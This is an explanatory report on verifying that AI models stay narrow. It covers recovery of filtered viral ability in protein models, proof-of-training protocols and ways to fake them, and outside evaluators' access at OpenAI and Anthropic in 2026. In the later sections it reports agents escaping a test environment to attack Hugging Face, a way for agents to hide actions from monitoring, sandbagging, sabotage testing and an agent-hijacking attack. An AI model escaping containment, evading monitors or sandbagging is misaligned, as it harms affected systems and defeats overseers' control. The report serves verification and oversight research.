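Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins in all three tests, at least at the larger sizes. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.161, so the typical probability the model assigned to the correct amino acid fell by about 15 per cent. At 3 billion parameters, removing viral proteins lowered the correlation on viral mutations by 0.124 and the accuracy of contact predictions by 2.8 percentage points. Performance on other proteins hardly changed, and contact predictions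 for them improved slightly.

The gap grew with model size because unfiltered models improved faster on viral proteins as they got bigger. It also varied widely between virus families. Among families with enough test sequences to compare, retroviruses, which include HIV, accounted for about 78 per cent of the language-modelling loss at 3 billion parameters. They were also the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues were confident that mutation predictions had got worse. The unfiltered models had been best at retroviruses, so filtering could reduce performance more there. A certificate based on the average would therefore overstate the filter's effect on most other viruses.

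### Recovery for less than 80 dollars

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins that the filter had removed. They counted a model as recovered when it first matched or beat the unfiltered model of the same size. One exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations and costs about 3.30 dollars, under their assumptions that an H100 chip runs at 34 per cent of its rated speed and rents for 4 dollars an hour. For language modelling, on the group of viral proteins that needed the most computation, recovery took the following amounts:

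| Parameters | Computation to recover | Cost in US dollars | Share of the original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOP | 1–1.50 | 0.1–0.2% |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOP | 14–15 | 0.3–0.4% |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOP | 47–79 | 0.25–0.42% |

The last column comes from the rule of six operations per parameter per token. The largest model trained on 315 billion tokens, so its original training took

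6 × 3 × 10⁹ × 315 × 10⁹ ≈ 5.7 × 10²¹ operations.

Even the upper estimate of 24 exaFLOP is less than half a per cent of the compute needed to train the model from scratch, which would cost about 19,000 dollars at the same prices. Recovering mutation predictions took even less compute, at 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOP for the largest model, or roughly 16 to 23 dollars.

A halt would do little to prevent this. Scher and colleagues' draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and a cluster of that size could do the work in 45 to 75 minutes. *How to Catch a GPU* records another proposal that would limit post-training to 10²³ FLOP, which is more than 4,000 times the compute needed.

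Filtering is still harder to undo than most alternatives. Maiwald and colleagues cite work by O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered hazardous material from the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter language model. Undoing this took up to 10,000 fine-tuning steps, whereas Che and colleagues used at most 16 to bring back knowledge that developers had tried to remove from a finished model. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that those 10,000 steps would cost only about 50 dollars.

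The cost estimates leave out the work of finding suitable data. That is reasonable for proteins, because most of the relevant sequences are public, but it may not be in other domains. The range for the largest model is wide because the researchers scored it at only four points during fine-tuning. They also trained for less than a third as many steps as the original ESM-2, and the gap was still growing when they stopped, so a fully trained model might lose more. Since costs rise with model size, Maiwald and colleagues think recovery could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models.

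### Evo 2's modest recovery

A year earlier, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) had found that a little fine-tuning could also narrow the gap in Evo 2, which has more parameters than any of these ESM-2 models. The researchers applied the mutation test to the 7-billion-parameter version, using laboratory data on viruses that infect humans. Evo 2's correlation started at 0.034, close to zero. Fine-tuning for 28.9 hours on an H100, or about $116 at Maiwald and colleagues' prices, raised it to 0.164. An ESM-2 model whose developers had not filtered out viruses scored about the same.

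Wei and colleagues caution that this correlation is still modest and that the model's abilities are "not readily exploitable for malicious purposes". The fine-tuning restored a skill that is weak even in models trained on unfiltered data. In their own work, Maiwald and colleagues similarly note that ESM-2 does poorly on viral proteins compared with other protein models, and that no benchmark yet translates any of these scores into a risk of harm. The two studies give good evidence that the missing ability is easy to regain, but very little about whether anyone could do damage with it.

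Wei and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the effects of mutations from the activations of Evo 2 before any fine-tuning. It reached a correlation of 0.159, almost as high as fine-tuning had achieved. A similar probe on the chatbot Llama-3.1-8B reached about 0.10, so part of Evo 2's score came from the probe's own training on laboratory data. The remaining difference suggests that Evo 2 had learned something useful about these viruses from the genomes of other organisms. A test on how deadly influenza strains are to mice gave a similar pattern.

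### What each kind of access would have shown

A tester with black-box access could have prompted Evo 2 for an excluded virus and received random DNA. That result would have accurately described the model's present outputs but not shown their cause. Brixi and colleagues' own checks and Maiwald and colleagues' language-modelling and mutation tests needed output probabilities, which come with grey-box access. Probabilities measure the gap more precisely, but a low score is hard to interpret without an unfiltered model of the same size for comparison, since viral proteins might just be hard to model. Maiwald and colleagues note that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done on viruses without the filter.

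Fine-tuning would have shown the tester that about $100 of computation closes most of the gap. White-box access also allows probing, which would have shown that Evo 2's activations contain information about viral mutations that its output probabilities do not reveal.

Training records would have shown which viruses the developer left out, but even a truthful list can mislead. Maiwald and colleagues first removed the 434,907 sequences that a public database labels as viral. Their broadest filter also removed about 1.9 million sequences that were not labelled viral but were similar to viral proteins. A developer who removed only the labelled sequences could honestly report that the training set contained no viral proteins, even though the similar sequences would still be in it.

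The data list supports only part of what the tester certifies. It helps to explain why a model has little ability with viruses today, but it doesn't show that the model will stay that way. The filtered ESM-2 models had truthful data lists, yet they regained the ability for less than 80 dollars, a cost that only fine-tuning revealed. Training records therefore don't establish an upper limit on what a model can do after it is adapted to a neighbouring skill, although they had looked like the best available evidence for one.

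Evo 2 is also unusually easy to inspect, because Brixi and colleagues released its weights, code and training data. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, an article on governing biological AI, warns that outsiders cannot easily evaluate what a model could do when datasets are proprietary or state-controlled. Most applicants for an exemption would probably be harder to inspect than Evo 2.

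### Relearning viruses is different from learning to write software

If the certificate names proteins as the model's domain, a protein model that relearns viral proteins is still within that domain, so the recovered skill is no reason to deny it an exemption from a halt on general AI. The exemption depends on how few resources someone would need to give the model an ability such as programming. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned only on proteins, and Wei and colleagues only on viral genomes, so the resources they used are not estimates of this.

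Results from two teams suggest indirectly that teaching these models an unrelated skill would take a lot of training. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on every species but one in a genus (a group of closely related species), it learned to predict the missing species too, in less than an hour on one H100. When they left out a whole genus, the benefit mostly disappeared. In one virus family, prediction error on the missing genus fell by about 20 per cent after much longer training, and in another it did not fall significantly. Maiwald and colleagues likewise found that filtering out some virus families did little harm to performance on the others. If training on one group of viruses barely helps with related groups, a protein model is unlikely to have learned much that would help it with contract law. This inference is plausible, but it extends the trend far beyond the distances that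 either team measured.

Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, provide the best reason for doubt. They tested whether Evo 2 can work out an abstract rule from examples in its prompt, one of the abilities that make chatbots so adaptable. They wrote 100 rules that turn one string of eight zeros and ones into another, for example by reversing the string or flipping every digit. They gave Evo 2 the puzzles with the zeros and ones written as DNA letters and, for comparison, gave the same puzzles in digits to Qwen3, a family of language models.

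Both models' accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of examples doubled. With a single example, Evo 2 did far worse than always guessing the most common answer, so it was using the examples rather than prior knowledge of the puzzles. Evo 2 did best on rules that copy the string or change it locally, while Qwen3 did best where the answer depended on a single digit or on a summary of the whole string.

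Nobody had trained Evo 2 to do this, and the puzzles have nothing to do with biology, so a model trained only on DNA can acquire some general ability. A certificate of "no ability outside genomes" would be false for Evo 2. But reversing a string of eight digits is much simpler than writing software, and Breslow and colleagues did not try to train Evo 2 on anything else. Their result therefore leaves open how much this ability would help someone build a general model.

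The experiment also shows how to test a model that accepts only DNA letters, by translating an abstract puzzle into those letters. This wouldn't work well for an ordinary exam. Breslow and colleagues avoided translating existing language tests into DNA because the encoding would be unnatural for a genome model and would put it at a disadvantage. A low score on such a test would be weak evidence about what the model could learn.

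None of these three teams measured how much training it would take to give their models general ability. A tester with white-box access could measure this by training the protein model and a blank network on the same text and code. The blank network is essential at the budgets under discussion, because that much training would produce a small language model whatever the network had learned before. For example, an owner with 10²³ FLOP, almost 18 times the computation that went into Maiwald and colleagues' largest model, could train a network of 3 billion parameters on about 5.6 trillion tokens of text.

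### Recovering training data through the interface

Charnock and colleagues consider black-box querying compatible with strong security, which is probably true for a model's weights. But Mao, Wang and colleagues showed in *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) that queries can recover pieces of the training data.

The researchers gave the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 short stretches of DNA from bacteriophages and plasmids (small, usually circular pieces of DNA that bacteria carry) and collected many continuations of each. When a model keeps producing almost the same long continuation, it may be reproducing something from its training data, so they picked out clusters of near-identical continuations using only the generated DNA. They then compared these clusters with part of Evo 2's public training data.

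Across 304 runs, Mao and colleagues found 888 candidate clusters. Of these, 85 contained a stretch of at least 500 letters that matched the training data almost exactly. Such matches are hard to interpret because genomes are full of repeats and related organisms share long sequences. When the researchers required a match to a single record and rejected repetitive sequences, 22 clusters remained. They then removed clusters that had a nearly identical sequence in the collection that supplied the prompts. This left 11 clusters at a threshold of 99 per cent similarity and four at 98 per cent. Those four came from two places in the training data.

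This is a small yield from about 2.7 million planned continuations, and it revealed nothing private because the training data was already public. A company whose model contains valuable private sequences might still worry, especially if the inspector has related sequences to use as prompts. In Mao and colleagues' runs, lengthening the prompts from 300 to 500 letters raised the share of matching clusters from about 6 to 13 per cent.

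A developer could respond by limiting queries, but that would hinder the tester. Ruling out a success rate above one in a million takes about three million failed prompts, close to the number of continuations that Mao and colleagues set out to collect. A tester who sends enough prompts to support a strong statistical claim may also be sending enough to extract data, and the developer can't easily tell which the tester is doing.

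Extraction could also help an honest tester. If a model supposedly trained without animal virus data exactly reproduced a long stretch of an animal virus sequence that was not in the prompt, the tester would have good reason to reject the developer's data list. Finding no such stretch would be only weak evidence that the list is accurate, because the method rarely works.

### Pathogen data that an inspector may not be allowed to see

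The fine-tuning test for viruses needs virus data, which may become harder to get. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose that governments sort biological data into five levels by how much it could help an AI model learn dangerous skills. They note that more than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a conference marking the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering.

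The lowest level covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. The next covers sequences and structures from viruses that infect eukaryotes, the kind of data Brixi and colleagues left out of Evo 2. Users would need managed access to this data, with logs and download limits. Higher levels cover measurements of properties such as how easily a virus spreads or evades immunity. For the two highest levels, users would need prior approval and would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where researchers run their own code. The data stays inside, and only results that pass a check can leave.

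The proposal covers only newly created data, so the sequences that Maiwald and colleagues used would remain public, and a tester could still repeat their experiment. But testers would gradually fall behind developers with approved access to newer data, especially for the laboratory measurements needed to score the mutation test.

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controlling the data needed for fine-tuning would make it safer to release models openly, since users could not easily restore what a developer had left out. This is another way to limit the user instead of testing the model more deeply. It would work only in part, since Maiwald and colleagues found that fine-tuning the largest filtered model on laboratory data from non-viral proteins closed 63 per cent of its gap on one set of viral mutation tests and 33 per cent on another. Data controls also can't keep a protein model narrow,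 because anyone who wants to teach it English or programming can find the material online.

For the same reason, an inspector who is interested only in general ability doesn't need pathogen data to run the tests, but may need it to check the training records. Suppose a developer trains a protein model on restricted virus data and applies for an exemption. To confirm that the training set contains only proteins, the inspector would want to read all of it, including the part that the law keeps from unapproved readers. If the inspector isn't approved, an honest developer might be unable to prove its claim, and a dishonest one could hide text and code in the restricted part.

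The restrictions could also extend to the model. Bloomfield and colleagues propose that secure environments guard against training-data extraction and block the export of weights from models trained on highly hazardous data. An inspector who wanted white-box access to such a model would have to work inside the environment, under rules about which results may leave. A government might allow this for its own inspectors, but an inspector from a rival state would be asking to run code next to some of the host's most sensitive pathogen data, on a computer the host controls.

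## Checking the record of a training run

Brixi and colleagues published Evo 2's training data, and Maiwald and colleagues trained their own models, so readers have little reason to doubt what either team says about its data. An inspector who decides on exemptions has to be more suspicious, because a developer could train a model on proteins and English text, delete the text from its files, and hand over a list of proteins that looks just like an honest developer's.

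*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed a way to catch this. In the problem it calls "proof of training data", a developer has to convince an inspector that a particular dataset produced a particular set of weights. The inspector starts from one of the checkpoints that developers already save during training, repeats a short stretch of training on the declared data, and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint. Shavit had outlined the approach a few months earlier in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023).

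### Why the finished model is not enough

Models tend to predict their training data better than similar new data, so an inspector with the weights could look for texts that the model predicts suspiciously well. But Choi and colleagues found that this advantage peaks just after the model has trained on a text and then fades, which makes early training data harder to spot in the finished model. The inspector also has to guess which texts to try. Extracting training data by querying the model is no easier. Mao and colleagues recovered little from Evo 2 that way. Choi and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Goldwasser and colleagues on planting backdoors that nobody can detect by examining the finished model.

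A reliable data list would also make the other tests more efficient. The auditors of Cedar and Oak needed a separate fine-tuning run for every ability they suspected. An inspector who finds Python code in a protein model's training set would know to do the fine-tuning run for coding first.

### From dataset to final checkpoint

The protocol relies on hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, called a hash. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. A developer who publishes a file's hash therefore commits to that file without showing it to anyone.

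Before training, the developer hashes every record in the dataset, joins the hashes end to end, and hashes the result to get a seed:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r)

Here H is the hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the records, ∘ means joining, and r is a random number that lets the developer run several experiments on the same data. Public random-number generators seeded with s then set the model's starting weights and the order of its training data.

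This prevents the developer from working backwards from a finished model. Without the seed, a developer with a model trained on English could invent a run that seemed to produce it from protein data. It could pick starting weights close to the finished ones, or craft and reorder the data so that each step moved the weights towards them. With the seed, changing one letter of one record changes the starting weights and the order of all the records, so the developer can't fit the data to a model it already has.

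During training, the developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals. Afterwards it gives the inspector a transcript, which consists of the data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. The inspector recomputes the seed and confirms that it gives the declared starting weights and data order. Then the inspector re-runs some of the segments, the stretches between one checkpoint and the next. If a segment starts at weights A, the developer says it ended at B, and the re-run ends at B′, the error is

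error = ‖B′ − B‖ / ½(‖B′ − A‖ + ‖B − A‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the distance between two sets of weights. A perfect match gives 0. Two runs that move equally far from A in unrelated directions give about 1.4.

The last checkpoint must also match the model under test, which the inspector can confirm by comparing hashes. Otherwise the developer could submit a flawless transcript of a different model's training.

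Re-running everything would be the most thorough check, but a government that did so for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. Choi and colleagues re-run only a few segments and use a cheaper test on the rest. For each record d that they sample, they calculate

memorisation = average loss on held-out records − loss on d

If a training transcript is accurate, the model's memorisation of each segment's records jumps at the checkpoint that ends that segment. When testers look for these jumps in 1 per cent of the data, the new tests take about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training, not counting re-runs.

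### Attempts to fake a transcript

Choi and colleagues tried to defeat their own protocol using a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They trained it for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps.

In one attack, the researchers joined two runs after the ninth checkpoint, as a developer might to hide what the second run had learned before that point. The weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorisation of the data from before it. They then tried to smooth over such a jump with invented checkpoints made by averaging real ones. They could keep the model's overall performance looking normal, but the invented checkpoints lacked the expected jumps in memorisation.

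To detect omitted data, the inspector measures how much memorisation of each record changed during a segment and finds the lowest tenth of the held-out records. Few records that the model really trained on fall that low, while skipped records do so about as often as held-out ones. This gives an upper limit on the share of records skipped:

share skipped ≤ (share of declared records in the low band) / (share of held-out records in the low band)

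If 2 per cent of the declared records fall in the band, the developer skipped at most 0.02 / 0.10 = 20 per cent of the declared records. In the experiments, which left out 5, 50 or 95 per cent of the data, this measure consistently distinguished honest segments from those with omissions, even when only 5 per cent was missing.

Data secretly added to a training run matters most for a certificate of narrowness. Choi and colleagues tested this by adding either computer code amounting to 5 per cent of a segment's data or 50 per cent more web text. The memorisation test missed both additions, because an inspector can only test records that are on the list. But the extra training moved the weights further than usual, which made the segment stand out. Re-running the segment then exposed the mismatch.

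A developer could avoid the unusual movement by dropping as much declared data as it secretly adds. The omission test might then flag the segment, and a re-run could confirm the fraud. Choi and colleagues concede that their defences would miss a modest amount of data added to only a few segments. They also found that memorisation seems weaker near the end of training, which would make it a convenient place to hide data. They tested only language models and present the protocol as a first proposal, without proof that it is secure.

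### How many segments to re-run

Suppose the developer has falsified a share f of the segments, and the inspector re-runs n of them, drawn at random after the developer has committed to the whole transcript. The chance of picking at least one false segment is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the segments are false and the inspector re-runs 300, the inspector has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false segment (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95).

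This is the same arithmetic as for the 3,000 failed prompts, but it is far more useful here because a transcript is a finite list that contains every false segment.

The computing and storage needed for the check depend on how finely the developer divides the run. Re-running 300 segments out of 10,000 repeats 3 per cent of the training, whereas Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run had only 18 segments. More segments require more storage. At two bytes per parameter, 10,000 checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter protein model take up about 60 terabytes, not counting the other data needed to resume training from each one.

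Detecting a smaller fraud requires a larger sample. Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest filtered model's ability with viruses with at most 0.42 per cent as much training as it originally received. If a developer hid that much training in 0.4 per cent of the segments, 300 re-runs would have only a 70 per cent chance of finding it, and a 95 per cent chance would take about 750. The equivalent figure for English or programming is unknown, so it is hard to say what sample size a certificate needs.

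### Recording every update

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) check individual weight updates instead of long segments. Their software records a fingerprint of the data and the weights at every update. Each entry depends on the one before, so nobody can alter an old entry without breaking the chain. During training, the software replays a random 1 per cent of the updates to check that the declared data produced the recorded changes.

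A developer who falsifies k updates escapes replay with probability 0.99ᵏ, which is about 90 per cent for 10 false updates and 5 per cent for 300. Reversing O'Brien and colleagues' data filter took up to 10,000 fine-tuning steps, and a developer would have almost no chance of hiding that many. In tests on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, Liu and Sharma detected added, omitted and substituted data almost every time once there was enough of it to affect the model. When they split training over several chips, it took at most 19 per cent longer than usual.

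They also report that Choi and colleagues' statistical test often misses added data. Choi and colleagues had noted the same limitation of memorisation, so they added re-runs.

Liu and Sharma's system has a weakness that matters for a treaty. To keep costs down, it runs the program that signs the record on the developer's own machines, protected by code that is deliberately hard to understand. Liu and Sharma assume the developer can't forge or modify this program. That assumption may be reasonable for researchers competing on a public leaderboard, the use they have in mind, but it is a lot to assume of a government that wants to hide a model.

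### What a true record can miss

A transcript ends at its last checkpoint, so a developer could pass every check, then fine-tune the model on computer code and put the new version into use. An inspector could detect the change by comparing hashes again, but only with access to the model that is running. Even a complete and accurate transcript doesn't replace the fine-tuning tests, as the filtered virus models showed.

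A developer could also disguise the data. The protocol establishes which strings of letters went into the model, but not what they mean. Pairs of the 20 amino acids give 400 combinations, enough to encode every letter, digit and punctuation mark in English. A developer could encode a library of English books this way and declare the resulting strings as proteins. The hashes, seed and re-runs would all be correct even though the model had trained on English.

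To catch this, someone has to examine the data itself, for example by comparing it with public protein databases, though new or private sequences would have no match there. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a way for a developer to prove that a public classifier flags no more than a set share of the records. This might catch carelessly mixed data, but a developer who has the classifier can keep adjusting the disguise until the data passes.

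An honest re-run also rarely gives exactly the same weights. Graphics chips split long sums among many small processors, and the order in which the results arrive affects the rounding. The inspector therefore has to accept some error, and a developer can hide small changes within it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can't detect backdoors created by very small changes to the weights. The inspector also needs hardware that can repeat the developer's work, and that hardware can be expensive or proprietary.

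Developers can force their chips to add numbers in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that this adds 1.6 to 8.2 per cent to training time for a 7-billion-parameter language model on eight H100s. For one common way of dividing very large models among chips, the available settings for fixing the order cut communication speed by 64 to 89 per cent, so they propose writing new software for it. Narrow models small enough to avoid this method would be easier to check.

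Choi and colleagues' protocol also excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. Those attempts produce the data during training, so nobody can know it in advance and compute the seed. The exclusion matters less for a protein model that learns by filling in hidden letters than for an AI that learns by playing games or controlling a robot.

### How much the developer has to reveal

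Choi and colleagues assume that the inspector may see the full transcript and will keep it secret. Full access allows the strongest check, because the inspector can read the data, re-run any segment and look for disguised text. It also gives the inspector everything a competitor would need to copy the model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* assumes that developers would probably refuse to give it.

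The developer could instead reveal only a sample. It arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree, where pairs of hashes are combined repeatedly until a single hash stands for the whole dataset. To show that a record belongs to the dataset, the developer reveals the record and one hash from each level of the tree. For Maiwald and colleagues' 49.5 million protein sequences, that would be 26 hashes. If an inspector draws 3,000 records at random and all of them are proteins, the inspector can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.1 per cent of the records in the dataset are anything else, though that could still be 49,500 records. Since one record might contain an entire book, each record's chance of being drawn should be proportional to its length.

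Revealing only hashes protects the data completely, but an inspector can't tell from the hashes what is in the files. The hashes become useful when the developer later supplies the files somewhere secure and the inspector confirms that the files match them. Choi and colleagues suggest doing this on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust, and leave the details to later work. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a similar approach, in which devices on the network cables would record evidence as the chips work and inspectors would re-run random samples on machines with no outside connection. The paper keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback in case they become practical.

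### The price of a zero-knowledge proof

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. To prove a training step, the developer writes the calculation as a list of equations and commits to every intermediate value. Random challenges then test whether the values satisfy the equations, and a developer who cheated would almost certainly fail. The inspector learns that the committed data and starting weights produced the committed result, without seeing any of them.

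Such a proof is quick to check but very slow to produce. The review *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives figures for low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone. For language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step takes 122 to 249 seconds on one A100 (an older Nvidia chip), about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At this rate, proving 10,000 steps would keep the chip busy for two to four weeks. The review also lists a system from *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) that takes 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four chips, with no model size given.

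These proofs take a lot of computation partly because they need exact whole-number arithmetic, sometimes on numbers 256 bits long, while AI chips are fast because they use short, rounded numbers. A proof also has to account for every intermediate value. For a single fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-parameter model, this takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which fits on one chip only because the software handles one layer at a time.

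Training a model from scratch is much harder to prove. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that a proof would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. Maiwald and colleagues' largest protein model would cost about $19,000 to train, so at that rate its proof would cost more than $9 billion.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, say that proving a full training run takes too much computation to be practical for large language models, and they propose a more limited proof. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then picks test texts, and the developer proves how well the weights predict them. For a 13-billion-parameter model and a text of 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. An inspector could use this to confirm that a committed model scored badly on English without seeing the weights. The proof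 would not show which data the developer used, and a sandbagging model would pass.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think it is possible to prove a full training run if the proof covers only random samples of it. In their design, which nobody has built, the developer's chips publish hashes of intermediate results during training, and a device on the network records hashes of the messages between machines. The auditor later picks a step and some of the numbers from it, and the developer repeats the step and proves that those numbers are right. If the auditor picks 4,605 numbers, the chance of missing an error that affects 1 per cent of the numbers in the step is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰.

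They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training and that a working prototype is about 36 months away. Both figures depend on solving 13 open problems, the riskiest of which is proving the backward pass, the part of each training step that calculates how to change the weights. The design covers ordinary pre-training but not reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their parameters for each token.

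It would, however, keep the training method secret. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that zero-knowledge proofs of training usually hide the data and the model but reveal the procedure, which is often a trade secret. Hiding the procedure too doesn't help testers detect disguised data. A proof that a model trained only on the committed records is evidence of narrowness only if someone has established that the records are proteins.

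### How soon inspectors could use these methods

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways for states to check each other's AI work and estimates how long each would take to develop and introduce.

| Mechanism | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of training transcripts | High | Under 1 year |
| Starting weights from a seed that inspectors can check | High | Under 1 year |
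| Re-running parts of declared runs | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Proof that a transcript produced the weights | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Data centre that both sides trust | Medium | 1–6 years |

"High" means that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means that the mechanism needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. These estimates assume political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of the estimates. They also doubt that anyone can be sure that no other transcript could have led to the same weights.

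The registry is less useful than its quick timetable suggests. Scher and Thiergart say transcripts are so sensitive that they should probably stay encrypted except inside a data centre that both sides trust, where inspectors would also re-run segments. That data centre has the longest upper estimate in the table, partly because it may need new chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest that governments in a hurry could use simpler precautions, such as limiting how much information can leave the building and employing on-site staff who have little contact with the outside world.

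## What OpenAI and Anthropic let outside evaluators see in 2026

Outsiders can check a training record only if the developer gives them access to it. The best evidence of how much access developers will give voluntarily comes from the second half of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, promised to let outside researchers work inside their offices. The companies chose the researchers and negotiated the terms, so the access they gave is probably close to the most that a commercial developer would give anyone today.

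The researchers studied alignment (whether a model does what its developer intends) and the safeguards that should catch it when it doesn't. Nobody asked them to certify a model as narrow, but they requested checkpoints, training data and code, which a tester would also need to check a supposed protein model.

### Tests shortly before release

Outsiders have tested OpenAI's models before release since GPT-4 in 2023. According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, outside teams apply their own methods, and for GPT-5 they looked at subjects including hacking, deception and laboratory planning. OpenAI reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that testers of o3 received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. A tester looking for a hidden ability would want to choose the checkpoints, because a developer could hand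 over only those it saved after hiding the ability.

Outside evaluators often had little time for testing. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* reports that METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, made this complaint about its tests of o3. METR expected that more elicitation would have produced higher scores.

Government institutes test models under voluntary agreements with the companies. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The CAISI team first learned how the system was built, and later attacked the released version. It found two security flaws that it first judged useless to an attacker. After more work, it combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent, and this attack succeeded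 about half the time. If the team had stopped at its first judgement, it would have reported the product as safer than it was. A tester who runs out of time on a supposed protein model could make the same kind of mistake.

UK AISI, the British institute, tested unreleased snapshots of two Claude models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, for a tendency to sabotage safety research.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two companies also tested each other's models in early summer 2025. Each ran its own alignment tests, only on models that the other had already made public, with some of the safeguards outside the models switched off. Switching off an outer filter would expose a chatbot that a company had hidden behind an amino-acid filter, but it wouldn't restore an ability suppressed in the weights.

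For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information could appear in the public version.

Most of this access to models falls within AL1, the lowest of Charnock and colleagues' levels. AL1 gives testers 20 working days, but outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only a week.

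### Inside OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) left their test environment during a cybersecurity exercise and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, investigate on site.

The investigators had planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits, because they noticed gaps in the data. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. There was also too much material for three people to read. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they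 considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

A certifier would face both problems. Nobody can read 49.5 million protein sequences, so software would have to do most of the searching. Missing records would be a bigger worry, since a developer who wants to hide something will start by leaving it out of the records. If OpenAI had published a hash of each log as the agents produced it, the investigators could have checked the files against the hashes on the first day and seen which files were missing.

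In a separate pilot review from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. According to the Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the researchers worked on company devices that never left the premises. Among other flaws, they found a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored.

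This is a useful precedent for a certificate because it shows that a company will let outsiders read sensitive code if the code stays in the building. The publication terms were much stricter. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public saw only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The reviewers could not independently disclose those redactions.

OpenAI was expanding the monitoring system while METR and Redwood examined it, so their findings apply to the version in use on or before 21 July. OpenAI says it has since fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not checked the fixes.

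### Promises in September, negotiations in October

Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators with the same access as an employee, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by promising that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and within days OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence".

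Evaluators published their own minimum conditions that month, in a letter that more than 200 researchers have signed. They asked for control over their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. At the end of September, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document. Its pledges include working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), but the accord did not specify how such reviews should work.

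The companies and evaluators therefore had to negotiate the details. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Another said Anthropic's position towards some evaluators had shifted by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it kept the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

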